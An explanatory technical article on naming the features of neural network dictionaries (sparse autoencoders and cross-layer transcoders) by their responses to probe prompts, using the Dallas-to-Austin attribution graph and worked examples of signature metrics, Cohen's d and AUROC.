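# Labelling neural network features with concepts from their responses to probe prompts

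## Features, attribution graphs and the need for labels

Feature labelling means giving human-readable names to features, the components that researchers extract from a neural network's internal activity. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's output by the steps of the computation behind it. Researchers can now split a language model's activity on a single sentence into hundreds or thousands of features and estimate how they affect one another. The features are identified only by number, so nobody can read the resulting map until someone works out what they relate to, for example that feature 13154 in layer 4 has to do with Texas.

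### Features and dictionaries

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, which is the input to later layers.

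The usual objection to naming individual MLP neurons, given in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), is that a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, probably because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. So researchers look for directions instead, meaning fixed patterns across many numbers at once. A *feature* is one such learned direction, and its *activation* is a number that measures how strongly the feature is present at a given token. At most tokens, most features have an activation of zero. The full set of features learned for a model is its *feature dictionary*.

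A dictionary is itself a small neural network. It takes the model's activity h at one token and computes

z = f(Eh + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

The matrix E compares h with every direction in the dictionary, and the function f sets negative results (in some versions also small positive ones) to zero, which leaves z, the list of activations. The matrix D then gives each active feature its own output direction and adds these up into ŷ, a reconstruction of some target. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so that ŷ is close to the target while few entries of z are above zero. The list z is much longer than h, often 32 times as long or more, which leaves room for narrow features. Nothing in this training refers to human concepts, so a feature may match one concept neatly, only part of one, or several.

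The choice of target decides what kind of dictionary results. In a *sparse autoencoder* the target is h itself, so the features describe what the activity contains at one place in the model. In a *transcoder* the input is what goes into an MLP and the target is what comes out, so the features stand in for a piece of computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction for the third layer, for example, is

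ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the features in the first three layers, and D₁₃ holds the output directions from layer 1 to layer 3. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as an activation grows, so it comes close to counting the active features and does not punish a strong one much more than a moderate one.

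Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give shorter explanations than separate transcoders for each layer. On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven features, all about Copenhagen, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. However, if the original model does build up "Copenhagen" step by step, the CLT hides those steps.

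These dictionaries are large. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) uses a published CLT with 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with two billion parameters and 26 layers.

### The attribution graph

An attribution graph applies the dictionary to one prompt, the *seed prompt*. The standard example is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt, preceded by "Fact:", to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model answers "Austin", but the output alone doesn't show whether it got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to the capital, or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

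To build the graph, researchers run the model on the seed prompt with the transcoder's features replacing the MLPs. Even with the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of their test cases. Researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position. This correction makes the outputs match exactly on that one prompt, although the modified model may still compute them differently.

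The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, for the active features, for the leftover errors (which nobody can interpret) and for the likeliest next tokens. A feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes. An edge from a source feature s to a later node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the direct routes by which the source's output reaches the direction that t responds to. The edges into a feature sum to its activation before the threshold function f is applied, so they fully explain the feature's activation in terms of earlier nodes.

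That sum only works if the routes between features are linear, and attention is not linear because how much one position draws from another depends on the content of both. Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze the attention weights at the values they took when the model ran normally on the seed prompt, and do the same with the scaling factors that normalise activity between layers. The routes between features then involve only multiplication by fixed numbers. The graph can trace information from "Dallas" to the final "is", but it doesn't show why the model moved that information there. Ameisen and colleagues found an example of this gap in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it matters mainly by steering attention. *Tracing Attention Computation* (Kamath,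 Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to decompose attention as well, but the graphs that Birardi labels still use frozen attention.

*Influence* measures how much a node matters to the output through all paths, long and short. The calculation starts from the absolute values of the edge weights and rescales them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If N is the resulting table of weights, then

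B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. N contains the direct effects, N² the paths of two steps, and so on. A node's influence is its entry in B for the output token, or an average over several output tokens weighted by their probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature supplies half the input of a "Texas" feature, which supplies 40% of the input of a feature promoting "Austin", which supplies 30% of the input to the output token. That path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the "Dallas" feature also supplies 10% of the output token's input directly, its influence is 0.16. Because the calculation drops the signs, a feature that works against "Austin" can score as high as one that works for it.

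Influence is an estimate, but when Ameisen and colleagues switched features off in the original model, it predicted the change in output much better than activation did. Birardi found almost no correlation between activation and influence (r = 0.02), so a feature can be very active on a prompt and barely affect the output.

### Why people group features by hand

Even a short prompt gives a large graph, because each token has its own feature nodes. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionaries averaged 88 active features per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Dallas prompt has eight words, each a single token in Gemma-2-2B, so those rates would give roughly 700 to 1,900 feature nodes. Birardi reports 600 to 5,000 features per prompt before selection. The upper figure may partly reflect a software limit, since Birardi's published command for generating the Dallas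 graph caps it at 5,000 nodes.

Birardi prunes the graph by ranking the features by influence and keeping the smallest set that accounts for 95% of the total, which typically leaves 200 to 700 features. The Dallas graph is larger than usual, with 1,182. Even a pruned graph has far too many features to take in, and many of them do the same job. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with a D, and all three features feed the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues combine such features into a *supernode*, a group with a shared role and one name.

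Hanna and colleagues did this for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B. They picked out 22 feature nodes and named five supernodes, including "Texas", "capital" and "preposition followed by place name". The Texas supernode consists of six features from layers 4 to 20, all active at the word "Dallas". Using groups like these, Lindsey and colleagues found two paths to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one from Dallas through Texas and one directly from Dallas. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features promoting capital cities in general barely changed.

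So far, people have mostly made those groups by hand, clicking through features one at a time. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, put the work at one to two researcher-hours per graph, and Birardi cites about two hours for an experienced person. Even with this work, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their output directions or by their connections in the graph, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. The right grouping depends on the prompt, which makes automation difficult. For example, the three "digital" features belong together in an acronym, but they might not in a sentence where capitalisation mattered.

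### Labels from a corpus

Researchers usually name a feature without using the seed prompt. They run the model over a large collection of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and pull out the passages where it is highest. They often add the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses as the next word. A person or a language model then looks for what the passages have in common. Patel and colleagues give the language model GPT-5 mini five of the top passages, along with the promoted and suppressed tokens, and it writes a short description. The procedure is practical to run on whole dictionaries, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and attribution graphs, offers labels of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

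A feature's top passages show where it responds most strongly, which may not reflect what it is doing on a particular prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", their "Michael Jordan" group included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A labeller working from the top passages would very likely have called it a synergy feature. That might be the better name for the corpus as a whole, but it is useless to someone trying to follow how the model gets to "basketball".

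Birardi describes a plainer failure. Feature 12928 in layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B had the automatic label "AssemblyCulture", a term from Microsoft's .NET programming framework. Probe prompts about the Dallas question led to the label "(texas) related" instead. Birardi then found that the passage on which the feature was most active was a Texas government document containing both "Texas" and "Austin". This is only one feature and one passage, and a government document would fit other labels too. Still, anyone who relied on "AssemblyCulture" would have discarded the feature from the Dallas graph as noise. The corpus already contained evidence against that label, but nothing directed the labeller to check for Texas in particular.

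### Labels from chosen prompts

An experimenter can instead choose concepts that bear on the seed prompt, such as Texas, Dallas and capital cities, and write a few short texts about each, called *probe prompts*. They then run the model on these prompts, record the activation of every feature in the graph at every token, and summarise each feature's activations in a few numbers, such as how often it peaks on the same word. The experimenter uses these numbers to give each feature a role and a name, which Birardi's pipeline does by fixed rules. Finally, the experimenter tests the names by changing the features, for instance by swapping the Texas features for California ones to see whether the model's answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

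Probe prompts are easily confused with *linear probes*, an older and different tool. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict some property of the text, such as whether it mentions Texas. Training requires texts labelled with the right answers and produces a new direction chosen to separate the two classes. A probe prompt is a piece of text used to study directions already in the dictionary, so it requires no training.

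The two tools also serve different purposes. A linear probe tests whether the model's activity carries a chosen concept, while corpus labelling looks for whatever a given feature responds to, without a preset list of concepts. Probe prompting falls between the two, matching features from the attribution graph to concepts chosen by the experimenter. It can therefore detect a weak response to Texas that a list of top passages would miss, but the label can be no better than the list of concepts. For example, if a feature in the Dallas graph responds to American place names of any kind, but every place in the probe prompts is in Texas, it will look like a Texas feature.

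## Writing the probe prompts

The choice of probe prompts affects which wrong labels can be ruled out, because a prompt helps distinguish between two labels only if they predict different feature responses to it.

### From the seed prompt to five probes

Birardi uses a language model for most of the writing, in two passes. In the first, the model reads the seed prompt and lists its main concepts. For the Dallas prompt, these might be the city, the state, the idea of a capital, and the relation between a city and its state. In the second pass, the model writes four or five short prompts about those concepts, keeping the form of the seed prompt and varying its content.

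The first version of the pipeline used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the prompts. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so the same request could produce different prompts each time. Birardi then read the prompts and threw out any that were malformed or had the same meaning as another. In the online demo, users can edit the list of concepts before the model writes the probes.

Keeping the sentence form fixed across prompts makes the responses easier to interpret. Some features in the Dallas graph may depend on the construction "The … of … is" and have little to do with Texas. If a probe changed both the construction and the topic, and such a feature stopped activating, we couldn't tell which change was responsible.

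Birardi's set for the Dallas prompt has five probes. All five contain the word "is", and the second also contains the answer, "Austin". The set below uses invented wording but shares both properties.

| Illustrative probe | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| A large city in the state of Texas is Dallas | Features for Dallas from features for capitals, which this text doesn't mention |
| The capital of Texas is Austin | Features for Texas or Austin from features for Dallas |
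| One of the largest states in the country is Texas | Features for Texas from features for either city |
| The city that houses a state's government is the capital | The general idea of a capital from any particular place |
| The state containing a city is the one it belongs to | The relation of containment from both places and capitals |

The evidence for a label is the pattern of responses across the set of probes. A Dallas feature should respond only to the first probe, a Texas feature to the first three, and a feature for capitals to the second and fourth.

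The wording of the probes matters as well as their concepts, because the pipeline takes its names from words in the probes. Birardi reports a group named "seat" for the Dallas prompt, although that word isn't in the seed prompt. If the probes had described a capital without the phrase "seat of government", the same features would have got a different name.

### What a single peak leaves open

Suppose a feature in the Dallas graph activates most strongly at the final "is". It could detect the word "is", in which case it would respond the same way in a sentence about cooking. It could represent the context, such as a request for a state capital, and peak at "is" because the request is complete there. Or it could promote the next word, "Austin". All three explanations predict the same peak, so the feature's response to the seed prompt can't distinguish them.

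Other prompts can. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three invented texts.

| Text | Detector of "is" | Feature for questions about state capitals | Feature promoting "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of small is | Active on "is" | Silent | Silent |
| Name the capital of the state containing Dallas: | Silent | Active | Active on the colon |
| The University of Texas has its main campus in | Silent | Silent | Active on "in" |

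These predictions hold only if the model gives "Austin" a high probability after the last two texts. This type of language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A feature that promotes "Austin" responds when the earlier text makes "Austin" likely, whether or not the word then appears. The experimenter should first check the model's most likely next word. If the model hasn't learned where the university is, the feature may be inactive on "in" even if it does promote "Austin".

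One of Birardi's examples shows how using several prompts narrows down the possible labels for a feature. Feature 74108 in layer 20 responds to "is" and "the" across a range of probes, and its activation is highest just before the word "capital". The response to "the" is evidence against labelling the feature as a detector of "is", and the position of the maximum suggests that it promotes "capital". A single prompt with "is" before "capital" would have been consistent with either label.

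### Single prompts, matched pairs and collections

Birardi starts with a list of features and looks for their concepts. Researchers have more often gone the other way, starting with a concept and searching a dictionary for features that match it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with sparse autoencoders of up to 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their simplest method was to write one targeted prompt and look at the most active features on a chosen token. With "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features on "Bridge" were

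- a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- one for the word "bridge" in several languages
- one for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
- one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

All five respond to the same token, so the prompt alone could not distinguish them. Templeton and colleagues relied on automatic labels drawn from a corpus. They used the same approach to check how many concepts the dictionary covered, with prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five most active features on the last token, had a model describe each one, and asked a person to judge whether any description picked out the concept. For some concepts, none did. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. So if no feature responds specifically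 to a probe, the dictionary may lack a feature for something the model knows.

The most active features on a single prompt often related to punctuation, syntax or particular words. Templeton and colleagues therefore switched to sets of prompts, some written by Claude, and kept only the features active on every prompt in the set. They often added negative prompts and discarded any feature active on those too. Negative prompts were especially useful for images, because some features respond strongly to almost any picture. After they removed the features active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the one for the bridge.

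A *matched pair*, a stricter version of the same idea, is two texts that differ in only one property. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to track functions that perform addition. Templeton and colleagues defined a function called "bar" that returned x + y, and the feature responded to the name "bar". When they defined "bar" as x * y instead, the feature did not respond. They then wrote a pair in which "bar" contained no arithmetic of its own. Both texts defined an adding function "foo" and a multiplying function "goo", but "bar" called "foo" in one and "goo" in the other. The feature responded only when "bar" called "foo". Both texts contain a plus sign, so this is good evidence that the feature does not just detect plus signs.

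Researchers can also use a labelled collection of texts. To find a feature for insecure code, Templeton and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate a small set of secure and vulnerable programs by their feature activations, then took the features the classifier relied on as candidates. A collection provides more examples than anyone would write by hand, but the examples differ in many ways at once. If the vulnerable programs are also longer or older, a feature for length or age can look like a feature for vulnerability.

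Work on image models has relied on large image collections from the start. Network Dissection (2017) compares a neuron's activity with human annotations of the images, which limits its descriptions to the annotators' vocabulary, as *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. CLIP-Dissect (2023) accepts any list of concepts from the user and scores them with a vision-language model, so nobody needs to label the images.

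*Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ViSAE, a toolbox with a much larger probing suite of 64,000 images and a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts. The vocabulary has four levels, loosely modelled on the stages of human vision: colours and edges ("red", "lines"), textures and shapes ("wooden", "round"), objects and their parts ("cat", "wings"), and actions and relations ("jumping", "above"). To name a feature, Li and colleagues compare the probing images with the vocabulary using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. According to the paper, the suite covers concepts 20 times as efficiently as ImageNet, a standard image collection, and improves the accuracy of interpretations by 28.7% over existing concept sets.

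ViSAE covers 16,000 concepts, so it is much less likely than Birardi's narrower probes to miss the right one because nobody thought of it. But its 64,000 images come to only four per concept, or somewhat more in practice since most images show several things. The collection also wasn't designed around a particular output, so it may contain no pair of images that separates the two labels being compared. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that tests of vision features often need counterfactual data that isolates a single visual attribute. Such data is harder to make for images than for text. "Texas" can be replaced with "California" without changing another word, but a photograph of a wooden chair can't easily be turned into an otherwise identical photograph of a steel one.

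### What to vary and what to hold fixed

The right controls depend on the claim being tested. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that controls have to preserve whatever should stay the same according to that claim. A feature labelled as tracking a grammatical contrast should still track it when the words change. But if the label is a particular word, it would be a mistake to reject it because the feature stops responding when that word is removed.

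For the Dallas graph, this leads to different probes for labels that sound alike.

| Label to test | Hold fixed | Vary | A near miss that should not activate the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Texas" | The word itself | Topic, sentence form, position | A text about Houston that never names the state |
| Texas, however the text refers to it | Reference to the state | The words used, such as "Houston" or "the Lone Star State" | The same text about Oklahoma |
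| The relation "capital of" | The relation | The places | "The largest city in Texas is" |
| Promotes "Austin" | "Austin" as the expected next word | Everything before it | "The largest city in Texas is", where the next word should be "Houston" |

The last column contains *hard negatives*, which are texts that are close to the concept but shouldn't activate the feature if the label is right. Whether a text is a hard negative depends on the label. If the feature responds to the Houston text, that counts against the label "the word 'Texas'" and in favour of the label "Texas as a place".

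Bayes' rule shows why hard negatives are worth more than additional examples of the same kind. When an experimenter compares label A with label B, each new observation changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

Suppose the candidate labels for a feature are "Texas" and "any US state", and that the feature responds to 90% of texts that fit its correct label and 10% of other texts (these numbers are invented). If the feature responds to another sentence about Texas, the odds between the labels are multiplied by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so they stay the same however many such sentences are added. An easy negative, such as a soup recipe, doesn't change the odds either, because it fits neither label. But if the feature doesn't respond to a sentence about California, the odds in favour of "Texas" rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

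A positive example can discriminate between labels as well as a negative one if a rival label predicts no response. Templeton and colleagues used both kinds on a feature that responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. More misspelt Python variables would not have shown whether the feature was specific to Python or to typing errors. The feature responded to the same bug in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to "rihgt" in an ordinary English sentence about directions, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It could still have been specific to typing errors in code, but it also responded to a division by zero and an invalid input to a function, neither of which contains a misspelling. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though not necessarily all of them.

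Templeton and colleagues chose each test after seeing the result of the last one, and some language-model agents now revise their probes in the same way. Birardi's pipeline writes all its probes before measuring anything, and it has no step for writing texts that shouldn't activate a feature. In the first version of the paper, one example variation changes "capital of Texas" to "capital of California", which would make a good hard negative for a Texas feature. However, the pipeline's summary numbers don't record which probes shouldn't activate a feature, so even if the feature activated on this one, the result wouldn't count against the label as it should.

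Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a scale of evidence for feature descriptions, on which a label supported only by selected activating examples has weak evidence. The evidence is moderate if the label predicts responses to unseen positive and negative examples, and stronger if it also holds when tested on hard negatives and counterexamples. A label based only on Birardi's probes is near the bottom of this scale, however regular the responses look. Adding near misses would improve the probe set with little effort. For a Texas label, two or three sentences about neighbouring states would probably test the label better than doubling the number of Texas probes.

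A weak response to a hard negative doesn't refute a label. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges. The experimenter therefore has to compare such a response with the feature's response to clear positives, and ideally decides beforehand how strong a response would count against the label.

### Faults in a probe set

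A word that appears in every probe can create a false pattern. Birardi warns that if all the probes contain "is", a feature may seem to peak on "is" consistently without detecting any such concept, and suggests varying the entities and the syntax. The Dallas set varies the content but keeps "is" in all five probes. Adding a few probes with another construction, such as "Austin, the capital of Texas, …", would fix this. But it conflicts with the aim of keeping the form fixed, so a good set needs some probes that keep the form and others that deliberately change it.

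Probes that state the answer cause a different problem. When a feature peaks on "is", Birardi's pipeline names it using the next content word, which in "The capital of Texas is Austin" is "Austin". But the activation on "is" can't depend on a word the model hasn't reached yet. If the probe read "The capital of Texas is Houston", the activation would be the same, and the pipeline would name the feature after Houston. The answer in the name therefore comes from the person or model that wrote the probe, and only the prediction at "is" by the model being studied can show whether that answer is the right one. Stating the answer earlier in the text doesn't help, because the model may then copy it.

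Names with several meanings need their own probes. In Birardi's tests on paintings, the answer is the painter's first name, such as "Claude" for Monet. A feature that responds to "Claude" in a set of probes about Monet might represent the painter, the name, or French artists generally. A sentence about the composer Claude Debussy would help to distinguish these possibilities.

With only five probes, chance also strongly affects the results. Each probe makes up 20% of the total, so one odd sentence can move a feature across a threshold. A feature that responds to only 55% of the texts that fit its label would still respond to all five probes about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). That calculation assumes the five texts are independent, but prompts that one language model writes from one seed prompt are likely to resemble each other. Adding probes would take little time. Birardi puts the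 measurement time for five probes and 40 features at 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, so ten probes would take perhaps half an hour.

Short probes can miss a feature's response. Templeton and colleagues found a California feature that is most active on the text after the word "California", not on the word itself. A probe that ends with that word would understate the feature's response or miss it. They also found features for positions in a list that are inactive on the first line, probably because the first line alone doesn't show that the text is a list.

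Writing a fair sample of texts about a concept is also difficult. Templeton and colleagues say this is why they had more trouble measuring whether a feature responds reliably to texts that fit its label than whether the texts that activate it fit the label. A language model asked for sentences about Texas will tend to write typical ones that mention Dallas, Austin and perhaps oil, and a feature that responds only to such sentences would pass the test. Text not written for the test is a useful check. Templeton and colleagues used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language.

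Some features carry over less well between languages. A feature for the English word "is" need not respond to the French "est", so if the probes and the seed prompt are in different languages, a lack of response may only reflect the language. Any rule that relies on a list of grammatical words also needs a list for the language of the probes. Birardi's English pipeline failed on a French prompt partly because it lacked one.

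## Summarising a feature's responses in numbers

Running a model on the probe prompts gives one activation for each feature at each token of each probe. For the 1,182 features of the Dallas graph and five probes of about ten words, that is some 60,000 numbers. Most are zero, but there are still too many to name features by reading them all, and fixed rules need the same few numbers for every feature. Birardi's pipeline therefore summarises each feature's activations within each probe, then combines these summaries across probes into what Birardi calls a *cross-prompt activation signature* (CPAS).

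### Measurements within a probe

In each probe, the pipeline records the feature's *peak token*, which is the token with the highest activation. It ignores the special marker that the model places at the start of every text. It also calculates how concentrated the activations are:

sparsity = (peak − mean) / peak

The peak is the highest activation in the probe, and the mean is the average over all its tokens. Sparsity is 0 when a feature responds equally to every token, and it approaches 1 when the feature responds to only one token in a long text. If a feature responds to one token out of n, its sparsity is 1 − 1/n, however strong the response. This gives 0.75 in a four-token probe and 0.95 in a twenty-token probe, so sparsity values are easier to compare between probes of similar length.

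A figure caption in the first version of Birardi's paper instead describes sparsity as the fraction of tokens with zero activation. The two measures can differ greatly. For activations of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the formula gives about 0.68, but the fraction of zeros is 0.

The pipeline records three more numbers for each probe but doesn't use them in the thresholds for assigning roles. Each has a weakness when the feature is usually inactive or when the probe and seed prompt differ in length.

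- *Cosine similarity* compares the pattern of activations on the probe with the pattern on the seed prompt. If the comparison goes position by position, one extra word near the start of the probe can reduce the similarity from 1 to 0, even though the feature still responds to the same word.
- The *robust z-score* measures how far an activation is from the feature's usual level, typically as (activation − median) / interquartile range. A few extreme values barely affect it. But if a feature is silent at more than three quarters of the baseline tokens, the median and the interquartile range are both zero, and the formula breaks down.
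- *Activation density* is the fraction of tokens above the 75th percentile. If the percentile comes from the probe itself, only about a quarter of the tokens can ever exceed it, so it has to come from a wider sample to be informative.

### Combining the probes

To combine the probes, the pipeline checks each peak token against a list of grammatical words. It treats words such as "is" and "the" as *functional tokens* and words that carry content, such as "Texas", as *semantic tokens*. The signature then has these fields:

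| Field | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Peak consistency | Probes that share the most common peak token, divided by all probes |
| Distinct peaks | Number of different peak tokens among the active probes |
| Functional share | Probes with a functional peak, divided by all probes |
| Functional confidence | Peak consistency among the probes with a functional peak |
| Semantic confidence | Peak consistency among the probes with a semantic peak |
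| Functional-versus-semantic difference | 100 × (max_func − max_sem) / max_overall |
| Median sparsity | Median of (peak − mean) / peak across the probes |

In the sixth row, max_func is the feature's highest activation on any functional token, max_sem is its highest on any semantic token, and max_overall is the larger of the two. The difference runs from −100 for a feature that responds only to content words to 100 for one that responds only to grammatical words. The two "confidence" fields are proportions, not probabilities that the label is correct.

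In a forum post about the pipeline, Birardi compares two invented features that both respond strongly to "Dallas" in the seed prompt. One peaks on "Dallas" in 90% of the probes, and on "Houston" and "Texas" in 5% each. Its peak consistency is 0.90, and Birardi calls it a stable Dallas detector. The other peaks on "Dallas" in 40%, on "is" in 30%, on "city" in 20% and on "state" in 10%, so its peak consistency is 0.40. The seed prompt alone wouldn't have distinguished them. These percentages need at least 20 probes, but the Dallas set has only five.

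Birardi's descriptions define some of these fields differently, and the differences can affect the result. The post takes only the probes that contain a given concept and defines peak consistency as the share of them in which the feature peaks on that concept's token. Suppose three of five probes mention Texas and a feature peaks on "Texas" in all three. It scores 3/3 = 1 under this definition, but 3/5 = 0.6 if the denominator includes every probe. Counting every probe lowers a narrow feature's score for not responding to unrelated texts, even though a good label would predict no response to them.

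The comparison of functional and semantic responses has changed even more. The post uses the percentage of probes with a functional peak, while the current version of the paper uses the difference between the two maximum activations. For example, a feature might peak on "is" with an activation of 20 in three probes, and on "Texas" with an activation of 40 in the other two. It would be 60% functional by the older measure, but the newer one gives 100 × (20 − 40) / 40 = −50, which makes it mainly semantic.

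### The signature of feature 74108

Birardi reports the activations of feature 74108 in layer 20, which appears to promote the word "capital". On the second Dallas probe, it activates at 26.3 on "is". On the fourth, which has 16 words, it activates on four functional words, at 17.0, 20.9, 29.9 and 62.9. The calculation below treats all its other activations as zero, including those on the remaining three probes.

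The mean activation on the fourth probe is (17.0 + 20.9 + 29.9 + 62.9) / 16 ≈ 8.17, so its sparsity is

(62.9 − 8.17) / 62.9 ≈ 0.87

The second probe scores about 0.86, the value for one active word in seven. The fourth probe has four active words, but it is also longer, so its score is almost the same. A single active word among 16 would have scored 0.94.

The feature doesn't respond to content words, so max_sem is 0 and the functional-versus-semantic difference is 100 × (62.9 − 0) / 62.9 = 100. The other fields depend on which probes count as active. The peak in the fourth probe comes just before "capital", so it is presumably on "the", which would put the two peaks on different words.

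| Field | Only probe 4 counts | Probes 2 and 4 count | All five count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak consistency | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Distinct peaks | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Functional share | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Functional-versus-semantic difference | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Median sparsity | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0, if silent probes score 0 |

The left-hand column would apply if a probe had to reach half of the feature's highest activation to count as active, since 26.3 is less than half of 62.9. In the right-hand column, the three silent probes have a peak and a mean of zero, so the sparsity formula divides zero by zero. A program might replace the result with 0, and the median would then make a sharply focused feature look completely diffuse. Leaving out the silent probes avoids this.

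Silent probes can also produce false peaks. When every value is zero, software that finds the maximum often returns the first position. A silent probe that begins with "The" would then count as having a functional peak.

Functional confidence depends on which peaks count as the same. Birardi describes this feature's functional peaks as highly consistent across prompts. With one peak on "is" and another on "the", functional confidence is 0.5 if the words count separately and 1 if all functional words count as the same type of token. Counting them together suits a feature that promotes a word, since such a feature may peak on "is" in one text and on "the" in another. But every functional peak then agrees with every other, so the number is nearly meaningless as a measure of consistency.

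### Comparing concept texts with control texts

The CPAS fields don't show whether a feature stays inactive on texts where it should. To test this, researchers compare the feature's activations on texts that contain a concept with its activations on control texts that don't. This approach predates feature dictionaries and comes from work on neurons, such as Network Dissection, which used annotated images. Similarly, a 2020 search for "expert units" in language models ranked neurons by how well they separated sentences with a concept from sentences without it. Later work has mostly kept this design but tests dictionary features instead of neurons.

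Each text must first be reduced to one number per feature, usually the feature's highest or average activation across the text's tokens, or its activation at one chosen token. Suppose a feature's highest activations are 0, 6, 8 and 10 on four texts about Texas, and 0, 0, 2 and 2 on four control texts. There are several ways to score how well these activations separate the two groups.

The *difference of means* is 6 − 1 = 5. It has the same units as the activations, so features with large activations tend to come out on top even if they separate the texts poorly. *Cohen's d* corrects for this by dividing the difference by the typical spread within the groups:

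d = (mean₁ − mean₀) / √((variance₁ + variance₀) / 2)

The subscript 1 stands for the concept texts and 0 for the controls. In the example the variances are about 18.67 and 1.33, which average 10, so d = 5/√10 ≈ 1.58.

*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen concept text has a higher activation than a randomly chosen control text, with ties counted as half:

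AUROC = (wins + ties/2) / number of pairs

The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of concept and control texts. The concept texts with activations of 6, 8 and 10 each score higher than all four controls, which accounts for 12 pairs. The concept text with an activation of 0 ties with two controls and scores lower than the other two. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 1)/16 ≈ 0.81. An AUROC of 1 means that every concept text scores higher than every control text, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

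A simpler score uses only whether the feature fires. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a set of sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, counts a feature as firing on a text if its activation is above zero at any token. The score is the firing rate on concept texts minus the rate on control texts, which in the example is 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25. If we replaced every positive activation with 1, AUROC would equal 0.5 plus half this score, or 0.625. The AUROC with the original activations is 0.81, and the difference comes from the strength of the responses.

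The scores react differently to changes in the activations:

| Change to the example | Difference of means | Cohen's d | AUROC | Difference in firing rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.58 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Multiply every activation by 10 | 50 | 1.58 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Raise the 10 to 50 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the feature responds more strongly to one Texas text and the same as before to everything else, but Cohen's d falls because the extreme value raises the spread proportionally more than the difference of means. Feature activations often include many zeros and a few very high values, so a low d can be a poor reason to reject a label.

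In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used Cohen's d to find features for topic (sports versus business news), sentiment and style in four diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many positions in parallel. Values of d were two to three times as large for the topic features as for the sentiment features. A single cut-off for d would therefore favour some kinds of concepts over others, so it makes more sense to rank features within a concept than across concepts.

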